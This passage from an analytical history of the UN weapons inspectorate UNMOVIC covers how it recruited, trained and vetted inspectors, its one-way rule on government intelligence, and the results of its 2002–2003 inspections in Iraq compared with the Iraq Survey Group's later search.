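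Columbia University academics lectured the first group on Iraq's history, economy, politics and society, and religion in the region. Blix's plan also called for training in "national sensitivities" and in handling hostile situations. Gabon and others had accused UNSCOM of cultural insensitivity, and UNMOVIC wanted to avoid giving Iraq the same grievance. The lessons were also practical, since inspectors had to question Iraqi officials and search their offices without starting unnecessary arguments.

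UNMOVIC thought that trainees also benefited from working together before they went to Iraq. A month-long course gave trainees from different countries and fields time to learn how their colleagues worked, and gave UNMOVIC time to identify people who were difficult to work with.

UNMOVIC seems to have rejected few trainees. It had 23 people on its roster in December 2000 and expected to add 49 of the 58 from the second course. Some of the other nine may already have had jobs in New York. In February 2001, barely a week into the third course, it predicted a roster of more than 120, which would have required at least 49 of the 52 new trainees. It apparently expected nearly everyone to pass, so it must have done most of its selection through applications and interviews before the course began.

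Training was one of the larger burdens of independence. Blix reported in February 2001 that recruitment and training, which governments had previously done for UNSCOM, now took "very considerable efforts" by UNMOVIC itself. UNMOVIC still relied on outside help. Lecturers worked without pay, the United States and France provided staff, facilities and site visits free of charge for the first two courses, and Austria, Germany and Sweden did the same for the third. UNMOVIC could hardly have done without this help, because its trainees needed to see real weapons technology and only governments and companies could show it to them. Using a different country's facilities for each course at least meant that no single government trained all the inspectors.

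UNMOVIC had so long to train its inspectors because Iraq kept it out until November 2002. UNSCOM had no such interval to design and teach a course, so the comparison between the two commissions is weaker evidence about their managers than it first appears. If Iraq had admitted UNMOVIC in the spring of 2000, Blix would have had to choose between sending untrained inspectors and borrowing experienced ones.

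The delay also meant that people who finished the first course in August 2000 waited at least 27 months for a chance to use their training. UNMOVIC sent them a newsletter, set up a website and offered further training. But it could not stop people from changing jobs or losing interest, so being on the roster did not guarantee that someone was available.

### How big a roster has to be

A roster looks larger than it is, because its members have other jobs and can spend only part of the year in the field. Some will also say no when the call comes. A simple formula gives the number of people required to keep a certain number of field posts filled all year:

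roster size = field posts ÷ (share of the year each person serves × share of people who accept a call)

An inspectorate with 100 posts would need a roster of about 667 people if each person could serve for a quarter of the year and 60 per cent of those called accepted. Each person on the roster would then fill 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 of a post, and 100 ÷ 0.15 is about 667. Both rates are guesses, not UNMOVIC's own data. The figure of 100 posts is close to the real number in late 2002, since Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, reported more than 90 UNMOVIC inspectors in Baghdad on 19 December.

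UNMOVIC never had that many. Its roster of 383 included 33 people who already had jobs in New York, which left 350 outside experts. On the same assumptions, they would have filled about 52 posts, and only 87 even if every one of them had accepted every call. To keep 100 posts filled with 60 per cent accepting, each inspector would have had to spend nearly six months of the year in Iraq, which few employers would have allowed.

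UNMOVIC was in Iraq for 111 days. If 60 per cent of the 230 people on the mid-2002 roster had each served three months in that time, they could have filled about 113 posts. The roster was therefore large enough for the inspections that took place. It would have been too small for the years of monitoring the Council had in mind, unless UNMOVIC had hired more permanent inspectors, as Blix planned to do if Iraq cooperated.

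The formula also treats all inspectors as interchangeable, but a missile engineer cannot stand in for a fermentation expert, so an inspectorate has to apply the formula separately to each speciality. On the same assumptions, it would need 27 fermentation experts on its roster to keep four in Iraq all year. There might not have been 27 suitable candidates in the world who had produced biological weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC called the roster "a real asset" because the commission could recruit for particular gaps, but admitted that it could not fill them all. It also remained short of interpreters.

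### Jack McGeorge and the missing background checks

In late November 2002, just as inspections resumed, the Washington Post looked into the background of Harvey John "Jack" McGeorge, an American munitions analyst. McGeorge, 53, had worked as a bomb disposal specialist in the US Marines and for the Secret Service. Since 1983 he had run a company that sold governments equipment for defending against biological terrorism. An internet search showed that he had also helped found or lead several organisations for sadomasochists.

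UNMOVIC knew a good deal about one inspector's professional life. A State Department official had invited him to apply, Blix had interviewed him, and he had trained with UNMOVIC in February 2001, according to *UN struggles to explain away presence of weapons inspector with S&M fetish* (Sengupta, 2002). After waiting 21 months, he was in New York, about to leave for Baghdad. Neither the UN nor the State Department had asked about his private life, and he had not hidden it.

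The story led UNMOVIC to admit that it did not check its inspectors' backgrounds. Buchanan said that with applicants from so many countries, the UN did "not have the capability to do that". The State Department had not checked McGeorge either and said it had only passed on names, so each organisation could assume that the other had checked him more closely.

McGeorge offered to resign to avoid damaging UNMOVIC. One UN official in Baghdad told Sengupta that he hoped McGeorge would go, but Blix decided to keep him. A UN spokeswoman said that Blix considered McGeorge "highly qualified and competent" and knew of no misconduct that would require him to leave, according to CNN's *Weapons Inspectors Not in Field Today* (2002). CNN also reported that the UN did not intend to change how it hired inspectors.

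Blix was right to treat McGeorge's sex life as irrelevant. McGeorge had been open about it, so the usual security concern, that a foreign government could blackmail someone with a secret, did not apply. Critics had a somewhat better point about his qualifications, since he had no degree in biochemistry, chemical engineering or any of the other specialised fields in which UNMOVIC said it wanted inspectors. But he was going to Iraq as a munitions analyst, and his military training was in explosives and in chemical and biological agents.

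His business might have deserved more attention than it got. He charged $595 for seminars on turning chemical and biological agents into weapons, and advertised himself as a "certified United Nations inspector". Roster inspectors keep their ordinary jobs, which can give them a financial interest in the subject of their inspections. UNMOVIC's contracts made inspectors answerable to the UN during a mission, but did much less to restrict what they sold before and afterwards.

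Iraq quickly made use of the story. A Foreign Ministry official complained that McGeorge was "a former member of their Secret Service" and asked how many more people like him the Americans were putting on the teams. The official may have mistaken the Secret Service, a bodyguard service, for an intelligence agency, or may have pretended to. UNMOVIC could only answer that McGeorge was technically very competent, because it had not checked whether any of its inspectors had ties to an intelligence service.

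CNN's correspondent wrongly said that governments put forward all the candidates, when half of the first 100 had applied directly. She also said that only people from the private sector could now serve, but neither the resolution nor Blix's plan contains such a rule. She was right that nobody could be sure whom the inspectors sympathised with.

If UNMOVIC had required inspectors to have security clearances, as critics told CNN it should, every government could have vetoed its own nationals, because governments investigate and clear their own citizens. People from countries without a trusted clearance system would also have found it hard to get in. Nor would a clearance have shown that an inspector was independent of the government that issued it, since the American intelligence officers who joined UNSCOM's teams presumably had high-level clearances.

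UNMOVIC could still have vetted applicants more thoroughly without becoming an investigative agency. A web search would have turned up everything about McGeorge that embarrassed it. It could have telephoned former employers, checked degrees, and asked applicants to declare business interests and any past work for an intelligence service. A determined spy would have lied on the form, but UNMOVIC would have had grounds to dismiss anyone it caught lying and a better answer for the Iraqi official.

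### The UNSCOM veterans

The loss of experienced people was the most common complaint about UNMOVIC in 2002. Sengupta reported that American officials said Blix had assembled an inexperienced team and left out former UNSCOM inspectors he considered too aggressive. They also wanted more Americans and Britons on the teams. Some former inspectors told CNN that their successors did not know enough to work in Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) was friendlier to the inspections, but it too urged Blix to supplement his team of new investigators.

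At his first press conference, in March 2000, Blix said that UNMOVIC was very likely to hire some UNSCOM inspectors because it needed their knowledge of past inspections. But they would have to compete with outside candidates and give their complete allegiance to UNMOVIC and the UN. In his plan the following month, he made the same offer and described a mixture of "renewal and continuity" as the best way to limit the loss of knowledge.

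Blix also faced pressure from the other side. According to the Washington Institute, he was resisting Council members who wanted to please Iraq by keeping "dedicated, knowledgeable, and experienced" arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC. His resistance is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted to get rid of the veterans, though it does not prove that he treated all of them fairly.

UNMOVIC probably lost more of UNSCOM's experienced staff to delay than to its new hiring rules. By April 2000, when Blix wrote his plan, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, before he could hire or reject anyone. Inspections had stopped sixteen months earlier, and many of these people had regular jobs to return to. UNMOVIC later estimated that it had kept "perhaps around one third" of UNSCOM's experienced staff, roughly the share still there when Blix arrived. The two figures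 may not describe exactly the same group, and UNMOVIC may have turned away good candidates who had left and wanted to return.

The new terms must still have discouraged some experts. Someone from a national laboratory could no longer work in New York while keeping a government salary and a job to return to at home. Those unwilling to give that up could join the roster instead, but they first had to take a month-long course, even if they had already inspected Iraq many times.

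UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives, and its new staff spent much of the waiting period reading them. They could learn from the files which buildings UNSCOM had visited and what it had found, but they were less likely to learn which Iraqi manager tended to lie or what a factory had looked like before somebody rearranged it. UNMOVIC concluded that such knowledge "takes time to build" and is easy to underestimate.

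American officials tended to complain about inspectors' nationality and experience together, but the two complaints were separate. UNSCOM's most experienced people were disproportionately American and British, so a commission that recruited from more countries was bound to lose some expertise. UNMOVIC believed the benefit was that Iraq could not plausibly accuse everyone on such mixed teams of having a hidden agenda. Iraq could still accuse individuals, as it did with McGeorge, but the accusation no longer covered most of the people in charge.

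### Competition for experienced staff

The shortage of experienced people caused trouble inside UNMOVIC once inspections began. UNSCOM's few experts had planned inspections and analysed the results together. Blix had split this work between two divisions, one for planning and operations and the other for analysis and assessment. Staff would rotate between them, so that analysts knew what an inspection was like and inspectors knew what the analysts needed.

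The rotation broke down almost immediately. UNMOVIC had to run inspections in Iraq while writing detailed reports for the Council, and both required people who knew the subject well. Experienced staff who went to Baghdad as chief inspectors were not available to write the reports in New York, and UNMOVIC describes the result as a "tug of war" between the divisions.

UNMOVIC's rules allowed only headquarters staff, of whom there were about 60, to serve as chief inspectors. UNSCOM had often brought in chief inspectors from outside its headquarters, especially to lead the monitoring teams in Baghdad. UNMOVIC's policy had advantages, because headquarters staff had longer contracts, knew the organisation and answered to a director who saw them regularly. But people on the roster could serve only as team members, however large the roster was.

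UNMOVIC thought the problem might have eased as roster inspectors gained experience and could take over more of the work, but few had the chance before the UN withdrew its inspectors in March 2003.

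## How UNMOVIC handled intelligence from governments

UNMOVIC's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, but they still had to decide where to look. A box of weapons documents could be hidden in a private house, and inspectors could not search every house in the country. Foreign governments could narrow the search because they questioned defectors, intercepted messages and knew what their own companies had sold. UNMOVIC reports that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes by 1990. Many of their records were outside Iraq, where Iraqi officials could not destroy them. In the 1990s one government passed on information about Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and this helped force Iraq to reveal more about its biological weapons.

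Ekéus wrote in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors and other experts, that inspections had supplied far more information than governments, but that an inspectorate still needed intelligence. More than 30 governments had given UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five had done so regularly. An inspectorate therefore depended on a few intelligence services that had their own interest in Iraq, and UNSCOM had given them a great deal in return. UNMOVIC wanted to receive their tips without giving them anything back.

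### The one-way rule

UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence came from the Amorim panel, whose report Amorim (1999) sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. Paragraph 56 of the report is meant to reassure the governments that supply intelligence. In it, the panel called for clear procedures for receiving, storing and sharing sensitive information, and predicted that governments would provide more if they trusted the inspectorate's security. In paragraph 57, the panel limited what governments could expect in return. It said that the inspectorate should judge information only by its credibility and its relevance to the mandate, and that the inspectorate's "substantive relationship with intelligence providers should be one-way only". The panel did accept that the inspectorate might need to talk to providers to clarify information and refine its assessments.

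Blix put the rule into practice through a new Office for Outside Information, which he described in paragraph 37 of UNMOVIC's plan of April 2000. Governments could give intelligence only to this office or to Blix himself. The plan repeated that the flow of intelligence must be "one-way only" but allowed the office to ask providers for clarification. The office could also tell providers what might particularly interest UNMOVIC, a power the panel had not mentioned.

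*Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter in the report of Britain's official inquiry into the war, links UNMOVIC's creation to the spying allegations against UNSCOM. Blix had similar worries about Gateway, the American-run office in Bahrain, and thought it unwise to debrief UN inspectors there. His plan still included a UN field office in Bahrain, but he dropped Gateway, and UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus instead.

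### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose a government has a defector's statement and a satellite photograph suggesting that Iraq keeps banned missile engines in a warehouse near Mosul. At UNMOVIC, its diplomats can take the tip only to Blix or the Office for Outside Information. If an UNMOVIC missile analyst hears about the warehouse from a former colleague in a government laboratory, the analyst has to refer the colleague to the office.

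The official in charge of the office then judges whether the tip is credible and useful. UNMOVIC tried to confirm such information from independent sources, because it usually had no access to the original source. In this example, the official can check whether Iraq had declared the warehouse and whether earlier inspectors had been there. The photograph shows that the building exists, but not what is inside. If the government took the photograph only because of the defector's story, it adds little support for that story.

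The official belonged to UNMOVIC's Information Division but could not share sensitive intelligence with anyone, even the head of that division, unless Blix decided that person needed to see it. Under UNMOVIC's plan, one group of analysts identified additional sites for inspection, while the head of planning and operations proposed sites and dates and chose the teams. Blix would probably have had to tell some of these people about the warehouse. The inspectors who searched it might learn only where to go and what to look for.

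Governments have good reason to protect their sources, but UNMOVIC could not properly assess a tip if the provider withheld the evidence, and mistakes can go undetected that way. Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, showed Blix evidence that Iraq still had anthrax. Blix found it convincing, but it relied partly on a CIA document that UNMOVIC was not allowed to see, so he refused to state that the anthrax existed. The IAEA had a similar problem with reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. According to Blix, when the IAEA eventually obtained a copy of the alleged agreement, it concluded in less than a day that the document was a forgery.

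### What a question gives away

Allowing UNMOVIC to ask questions weakened the one-way rule, because a question can reveal information. If the office asked whether the defector meant the old warehouse or the one that Iraq finished in October, the government would learn that UNMOVIC was taking the tip seriously and had recent information about the site. If the government did not already know about the new warehouse, UNMOVIC would have given it intelligence. Asking whether the defector saw the engines before or after 12 January could reveal even more, because it suggests that something happened there on that date.

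An inspectorate can limit this by asking open questions, such as which building the defector meant and when he was there. It can also ask such questions about every tip, including those it does not intend to use. But this takes time, and open questions may get vague answers. Telling governments what interests the inspectorate is even riskier, because it shows them what the inspectors do not know.

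Even without asking a government anything, UNMOVIC could reveal that it took the government's tip seriously by inspecting the site. The government might see UN vehicles there on its own satellite pictures or hear about the visit in the news. A cynical government could send tips about ten sites to find out which ones the inspectors considered worth visiting.

Blix did not apply the rule rigidly. He later recalled that UNMOVIC had probably told governments whether it had found anything at the sites they suggested, rather than making them wait for his report to the Security Council. He thought some flexibility was reasonable. He was probably right, since telling a government that a warehouse was empty reveals much less than UNSCOM did when it handed over recordings of Saddam's guards.

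Governments also got information from UNMOVIC that was unrelated to intelligence tips. In March 2003 UNMOVIC presented a long paper on Iraq's unresolved disarmament issues. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, read it on the plane to a Security Council meeting, and Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, also had it. Blix said they had got it through the British and American members of the College of Commissioners, an advantage other Council members did not have. He said he did not know whether Straw should have had it.

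American officials also complained to Blix that inspectors had found drones and a device for spreading chemical weapons, and that UNMOVIC had not reported them. Blix's staff told him they were looking into both finds but did not consider them significant. It is not clear how the Americans knew. They could have heard from an inspector or a commissioner, or intercepted a message.

### What the rule cost

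UNMOVIC acknowledged that intelligence services normally expect something in return for what they give, at least to know whether their information was any good. It concluded that the one-way rule "may have discouraged some information" from reaching it, but had reinforced its independence.

Ekéus and Jessica Mathews, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought this drawback was too serious. Ekéus called feedback essential, because a government needs to know what inspectors found before it can judge how reliable its source was. He wanted the inspectorate to have a dialogue with each provider and keep it confidential from other governments. Mathews wrote that intelligence agencies would not keep supplying information without feedback on its value and accuracy.

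Feedback from inspectors helps governments judge their sources. If a defector's tips have led inspectors to three empty warehouses, the government that passed them on should be suspicious when he describes a fourth. But a confidential dialogue with each government would make it hard for anyone else to check what the inspectorate was giving away. Ekéus warned that governments would be tempted to misuse joint listening operations and wrote that there had been "clumsy efforts" to do so at UNSCOM. An inspectorate could avoid much of this danger by telling governments only the result of each tip, which seems to be roughly what Blix did.

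Ekéus and UNMOVIC also had different ideas about how to win governments' trust. Ekéus said the inspectorate's head of intelligence should be a Briton, Canadian, Australian or New Zealander with a background in intelligence, because the United States trusted those countries' services. UNMOVIC thought that having so many staff supplied by governments had made it harder for UNSCOM to prove it could keep secrets. Both views are plausible. The United States might prefer an official from a close ally, but the same official might alarm Russia.

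The state of the files would not have reassured governments that supplied intelligence. UNMOVIC admitted that neither it nor UNSCOM had a satisfactory system for storing and retrieving its material, and that some documents had been lost, misplaced or stolen.

No one can say how much intelligence the rule kept from UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC could not tell whether governments withheld information because of the rule or because they feared leaks, and private companies withheld information too. But governments did help despite the rule, giving UNMOVIC about 100 tips about sites to visit.

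### What the tips led to

Blix later said that UNMOVIC had time to follow up about 30 of the 100 tips. None led to a weapon of mass destruction. One led to missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally, and another to a stash of nuclear documents in a private house. Blix said that the tip about the documents had come from Britain and that the one about the engines might have. In February 2003 he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that intelligence had produced results of any kind at only three sites.

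According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British government used about 30 pieces of intelligence from human sources and satellite pictures to suggest 19 sites to the inspectors. UNMOVIC visited seven of them, partly examined another, and checked one more with ground-penetrating radar, which can detect hidden spaces underground. Blix noticed that some British witnesses to the inquiry seemed proud of getting "four hits out of ten", and objected that none of the hits was a weapon of mass destruction. The disagreement was mostly about what counted as a success. The tips had exposed real violations, because they led to engines and documents that Iraq should have declared, but these were not the weapons that Britain and the United States said Iraq had.

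UNMOVIC made one of its more important finds, a few empty chemical warheads, without a tip. The warheads were at a site Iraq had declared.

Government information was often out of date. UNMOVIC explained that weeks or months could pass while analysts studied a photograph or questioned a defector, and by then the tip might be useless. Some information was wrong, including the description of mobile biological weapons laboratories by an Iraqi defector known as "Curveball". UNMOVIC concluded that its own inspections produced more timely and accurate information than outside sources did.

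The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had no large stockpile of banned weapons. If so, the tips could not have led inspectors to one, and their failure is poor evidence that the one-way rule harmed UNMOVIC. More feedback might still have improved the governments' sources.

Blix thought the failures should have made London and Washington doubt their sources, and a simple calculation supports him. If each of the 30 tips had a one in five chance of leading to a banned weapon, the chance that all would fail was 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. If each had only a one in ten chance, it was 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tips were independent, but several may have come from the same defector. Iraq could also have emptied some sites before inspectors arrived. The real evidence was therefore weaker than these figures suggest, though still enough to justify serious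 doubt.

The one-way rule cannot explain why the British and American governments went on trusting the intelligence, because Blix gave them feedback. He reported to the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. Later that month he told Blair that UNMOVIC's faith in the intelligence had weakened, although he still thought Iraq might be hiding something. He said the same to Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser.

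### UNMOVIC's own pictures and laboratories

An inspectorate that can collect and check information itself has less need to bargain with governments. Amorim's panel saw advantages in the UN being able to draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures, and wanted it to buy monitoring equipment independently. UNMOVIC followed this advice for much of its work, but governments still supplied some important equipment, as shown in the table, which is based on UNMOVIC's own account.

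| Equipment | What UNMOVIC bought or hired | What governments supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Commercial images | Additional images |
| Aircraft | Helicopters, one with cameras for day and night use | American U-2s, French Mirages and German drones, which were still on trial |
| Inspection equipment | Most instruments, including everything needed for sampling | Ground-penetrating radar and some life-saving equipment |
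| Communications | Radios, telephones and computers | Encryption and a few specialist staff |

Satellite pictures made the biggest difference. UNSCOM had relied almost entirely on governments for them, which made others doubt the information. By 2003 commercial satellites could take images at a resolution of 0.6 metres, enough to show vehicles and small buildings. UNMOVIC bought these images and had its own staff interpret them, so it could study a suspicious warehouse without a government's help.

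Ekéus had doubted that commercial satellite images would be much use, because an inspectorate would need so many people to interpret them, and UNSCOM had employed only two. This was a good argument against searching all of Iraq by satellite, but it was less persuasive against using the images to examine places UNMOVIC already had reason to suspect, which it often needed to do.

UNMOVIC still used the U-2, so its flight requests must have shown the Americans some of the sites that interested it, as UNSCOM's had. Iraq objected to the flights. Blix proposed adding French Mirages at medium altitude, Russian aircraft and German drones, and avoided American drones. Iraq accepted the flights in February 2003. Blix thought the mixture of countries had made the U-2 less humiliating for Iraq. It also meant UNMOVIC would not depend on one country for all its aerial pictures.

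Owning instruments also had a practical advantage, because UNMOVIC could choose them itself and train inspectors to use them before they went to Iraq. Relying on borrowed instruments could be awkward. For example, governments supplied the ground-penetrating radar that UNMOVIC used to check governments' claims about underground facilities. The radar found nothing significant. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with it, but ideally an inspectorate would not depend on governments for the equipment it uses to check their claims.

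UNMOVIC took particular care with samples because Iraq had disputed some of UNSCOM's laboratory results. Inspectors could screen a sample on site and then in UNMOVIC's Baghdad laboratory. If it needed further analysis, they divided it, usually into four parts. UNMOVIC sent two parts to separate outside laboratories, gave one to Iraq, and kept the last for reference. It kept strict records of who had handled each part. The laboratories had to return all their data to UNMOVIC, which drew its own conclusions.

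Under this system, no single laboratory could decide the result, and Iraq could test its own part of the sample if it disagreed. By 14 February 2003, UNMOVIC inspectors had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Three quarters had been tested, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations.

### Wiretaps and spies

UNMOVIC's communications were less independent than its laboratories. A member state had helped provide the encryption for some messages between Baghdad and New York, and UNMOVIC knew that countries with advanced codebreaking services might be able to read them. It accepted this risk because the encryption was mainly meant to stop Iraq from learning about inspections in advance. Developing its own system would have been slow and expensive, and might not have been any safer. Couriers carried the most sensitive material, and technicians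 occasionally searched the Baghdad offices for listening devices that Iraq might have planted.

This was a reasonable way to protect a surprise inspection, but it did little to enforce the one-way rule, because a government that could read UNMOVIC's messages could get information without anyone at UNMOVIC providing it.

Press reports in 2004 said that Blix's telephone had been monitored. In 2010 he told the British inquiry about similar suspicions regarding American and British intelligence, according to Arab News' *UN's Blix* (2010). "Some people thought we were bugged in New York," he said, adding that his only complaint was that "they could have listened more carefully". His remarks show that people at UNMOVIC took the possibility seriously, but do not prove that anyone listened to his calls.

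Hiring staff directly does not protect against wiretaps, because a foreign agency can record the calls of inspectors who are loyal to the UN. Better encryption, regular searches for listening devices and face-to-face meetings are more useful, though an organisation based in New York can hardly expect to keep everything secret from the United States.

Direct hiring is more useful against spies on the staff, but it cannot exclude them. As inspectors arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, Blix said he could not rule out that some were spies, and he promised to remove any who were. Direct hiring allowed him to dismiss them without asking their governments, but he first had to identify them, and UNMOVIC did not check its inspectors' backgrounds.

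Restricting access to intelligence reduced the damage an undetected spy could do, because inspectors could not reveal the source of a tip if they didn't know it. But inspectors on the roster often went back to jobs in government laboratories, where a colleague could ask them what they had seen in Iraq, and UNMOVIC would probably never find out.

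## How UNMOVIC's inspectors fared in Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Baghdad less than three weeks after the Council adopted resolution 1441, and began work two days later, on 27 November 2002. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress that many people had low expectations because Iraq had thwarted inspectors so often before. UNMOVIC had spent more than two years hiring and training its own people, and their 111 days in Iraq were the only field test of its staffing.

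### 731 inspections

In those 111 days UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before, according to Findlay's account for the Arms Control Association. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections. UNMOVIC's teams averaged eight people. They began cautiously, and until the new year they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, to see what had changed since 1998. From mid-January they followed leads from documents, earlier visits and intelligence.

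Iraq did not keep UNMOVIC's inspectors out of any site. They went to military camps, universities, private houses and the presidential sites that had caused a crisis in 1998. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) adds that they gave no notice, worked on holidays and saw no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew they were coming. At the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, including 84 inspectors. All except the aircrews and some staff lent by New Zealand and Switzerland worked for the UN under its staff rules.

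Iraq was less helpful about flights. It made difficulties over helicopters and delayed surveillance aircraft so long that the first U-2 flew only on 17 February, a month before the inspectors left.

UNMOVIC had less success with private interviews. It wanted to question Iraqi scientists without an official or a tape recorder present, and the first 28 people it asked all refused. By the end, 14 out of 54 had agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), though even they may not have spoken freely. American officials wanted Blix to take scientists abroad, presumably with their families. Findlay calls Blix's reluctance to do this UNMOVIC's one failure, but doubts that the scientists would have revealed much abroad either. Better staffing could not have solved this, because the scientists were afraid of their own government.

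The inspectors made modest finds, including 14 empty warheads for chemical rockets and 231 missile engines that Iraq had not declared. The most important disarmament was the destruction of Al Samoud 2 missiles, which Iraq had declared. Iraq's own data showed that the missile had flown more than 150 kilometres in tests, but Iraq argued that it was legal. UNMOVIC's staff studied the design, then consulted outside experts from six countries, including China and the United States. They concluded that every version could exceed the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." By the time the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and had 25 left.

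UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its old programmes, and no undeclared weapons of mass destruction unless the empty warheads count. But in his final report that June, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that the long list of items Iraq could not account for had not become shorter. The search was also far from complete. Inspectors had visited only seven sites in the southern third of the country, and Blix had told the Council in March that he needed months more.

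### The Iraq Survey Group's search

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, run by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, looked for the same weapons with far more people and time. Its first head was Kay, who had led the inspectors in the Baghdad car park in 1991, and its second was Duelfer, formerly Butler's deputy at UNSCOM. The Carnegie Endowment put the group's early strength at 1,300 to 1,400 people, of whom 200 to 300 were actively searching. By June 2004 it had 1,787 staff, according to the Iraq Inquiry, although the insurgency had drawn some of them into counterterrorism.

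The Survey Group had access to Iraq for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC. If it kept 200 people searching throughout, about twice the number of UNMOVIC inspectors, it did roughly twelve times as much searching. It could also question scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam.

It found no stockpile either. But in October 2003, *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report* described dozens of weapons-related activities and "significant amounts of equipment" that Iraq had concealed from the UN's inspectors. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Duelfer concluded that American estimates of Iraq's weapons had been mostly wrong but that the analysis of Saddam's intentions was probably right. The WMD Commission, which investigated the American intelligence failure, said the assessments that Iraq had biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme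 "were all wrong."

UNMOVIC thought Duelfer's report largely confirmed its own analysis, according to *Findings of US team confirms UN analysis of Iraq's weapons programme* (2004). UNMOVIC (2004) acknowledged that the Survey Group had discovered Iraqi purchases UNMOVIC had not known about, though the group's report left out some that UNMOVIC did know about. Duelfer told the US Senate that Iraq had tested drones whose range "easily exceeded" 150 kilometres, but UNMOVIC found no technical evidence of this, the Arms Control Association (2004) reported.

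The Survey Group's staffing was almost the opposite of UNMOVIC's. Its members came from the governments that had fought the war, and an intelligence agency managed them. It still reached the same main conclusion, so inspectors evidently did not need UN contracts to get the right answer. The contracts would probably have mattered more if the group had found weapons, because many countries might have distrusted an American announcement that Americans had found them. They could more easily believe a result that embarrassed the governments paying for the search.

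### Why Iraq let the inspectors in

Iraq's first response to UNMOVIC is strong evidence that direct hiring did not get inspectors into the country. Blix's staffing rules were in place by April 2000, but Iraq refused to admit anyone for more than two years. The rules did not change in 2002, but the United States began preparing for war. In March 2003 Blix told the Council that the inspectors' easy access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". He told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that the American military build-up was the main reason Iraq relented.

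Threats had also made Iraq cooperate with UNSCOM, but in late 1998 that cooperation lasted barely a month. Four years later Saddam was threatened with an invasion that could remove him from power, so he had a much stronger reason to let inspectors in everywhere.

The Council was also more united. It had created UNMOVIC with four abstentions but adopted resolution 1441 unanimously. In it, the Council ordered Iraq to accept the practical arrangements that Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, had set out in a letter. Blix said it was the first time that anything he had written in a letter "was elevated to world law". The resolution settled many arguments about the inspectors' rights before they arrived, whereas UNSCOM had quarrelled with Iraq for years over its mandate.

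Iraq had probably destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991, which helps explain why UNMOVIC found so little. Having few weapons also made it less risky for Iraq to let inspectors into its buildings, but that doesn't explain why it became more cooperative, since it had still obstructed UNSCOM for years after 1991.

Preparation and better equipment probably did more to speed up UNMOVIC's work than to secure access. Even the best-trained team could not have inspected anything if Iraq had kept its borders closed. UNMOVIC had chosen its priority sites during the long wait, and some of its other preparation, such as the training course, involved staffing. Its inspectors had eight helicopters and flew directly into Baghdad instead of landing at a distant air base. They carried smaller and faster detectors than UNSCOM's, and ultrasound devices for examining the inside of a warhead.

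Blix thought that the inspectors' behaviour also made a difference. He told the Iraq Inquiry that IAEA staff had often found UNSCOM "too 'Rambo'", while UNSCOM saw them as diplomats in striped trousers. UNSCOM sometimes arrived with 50 or more inspectors, which it needed to search large compounds, whereas UNMOVIC's largest team had 40. Blix believed that Iraqi officials had resisted UNSCOM partly out of pride, and he did not want his inspectors to humiliate or provoke them. He was not a neutral judge of his own methods, but direct hiring may have helped, because he could train all his inspectors to behave in the same way and stop employing anyone who did not.

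The improvement in access may also be smaller than it looks. Lavrov counted problems on only about five of UNSCOM's 400 visits in its last month. At that rate, UNMOVIC would have had about nine problems in 731 inspections. It had no refusals, which is clearly better. But Lavrov wanted to show that Butler's report was unfair, so his count may be too low.

### What UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors had achieved

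UNSCOM had a worse relationship with Iraq than UNMOVIC did, but it achieved far more disarmament. Outside the nuclear field, its seconded inspectors supervised nearly all the destruction of Iraqi weapons that UN inspectors witnessed. They also exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995.

Blix qualified the first of these achievements by pointing out that almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed were ones that Iraq had declared or that stood at declared sites, and that it had destroyed most of them by 1994. Overseeing the destruction of declared weapons takes technical skill and courage, but little detective work. In the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he said that UNSCOM had "hardly ever" found something that was really concealed.

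Exposing Iraq's biological programme took detective work. UNMOVIC credits UNSCOM with collecting enough evidence to force Iraq to reveal parts of the programme. Braut-Hegghammer's *Disarming Iraq* (2004), which is based partly on interviews with former inspectors, likewise found that UNSCOM's powers to investigate gaps in Iraq's declarations let it uncover information that Iraq wanted to withhold. The study attributes Iraq's declining cooperation to the Security Council's disagreement over when to lift sanctions, not to a lack of ability among the inspectors.

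Experts on loan from governments could therefore find a large secret programme. By 2002 there was apparently no such programme left in Iraq, so nobody knows whether UNMOVIC's staff could have found one.

### Saddam's accusation

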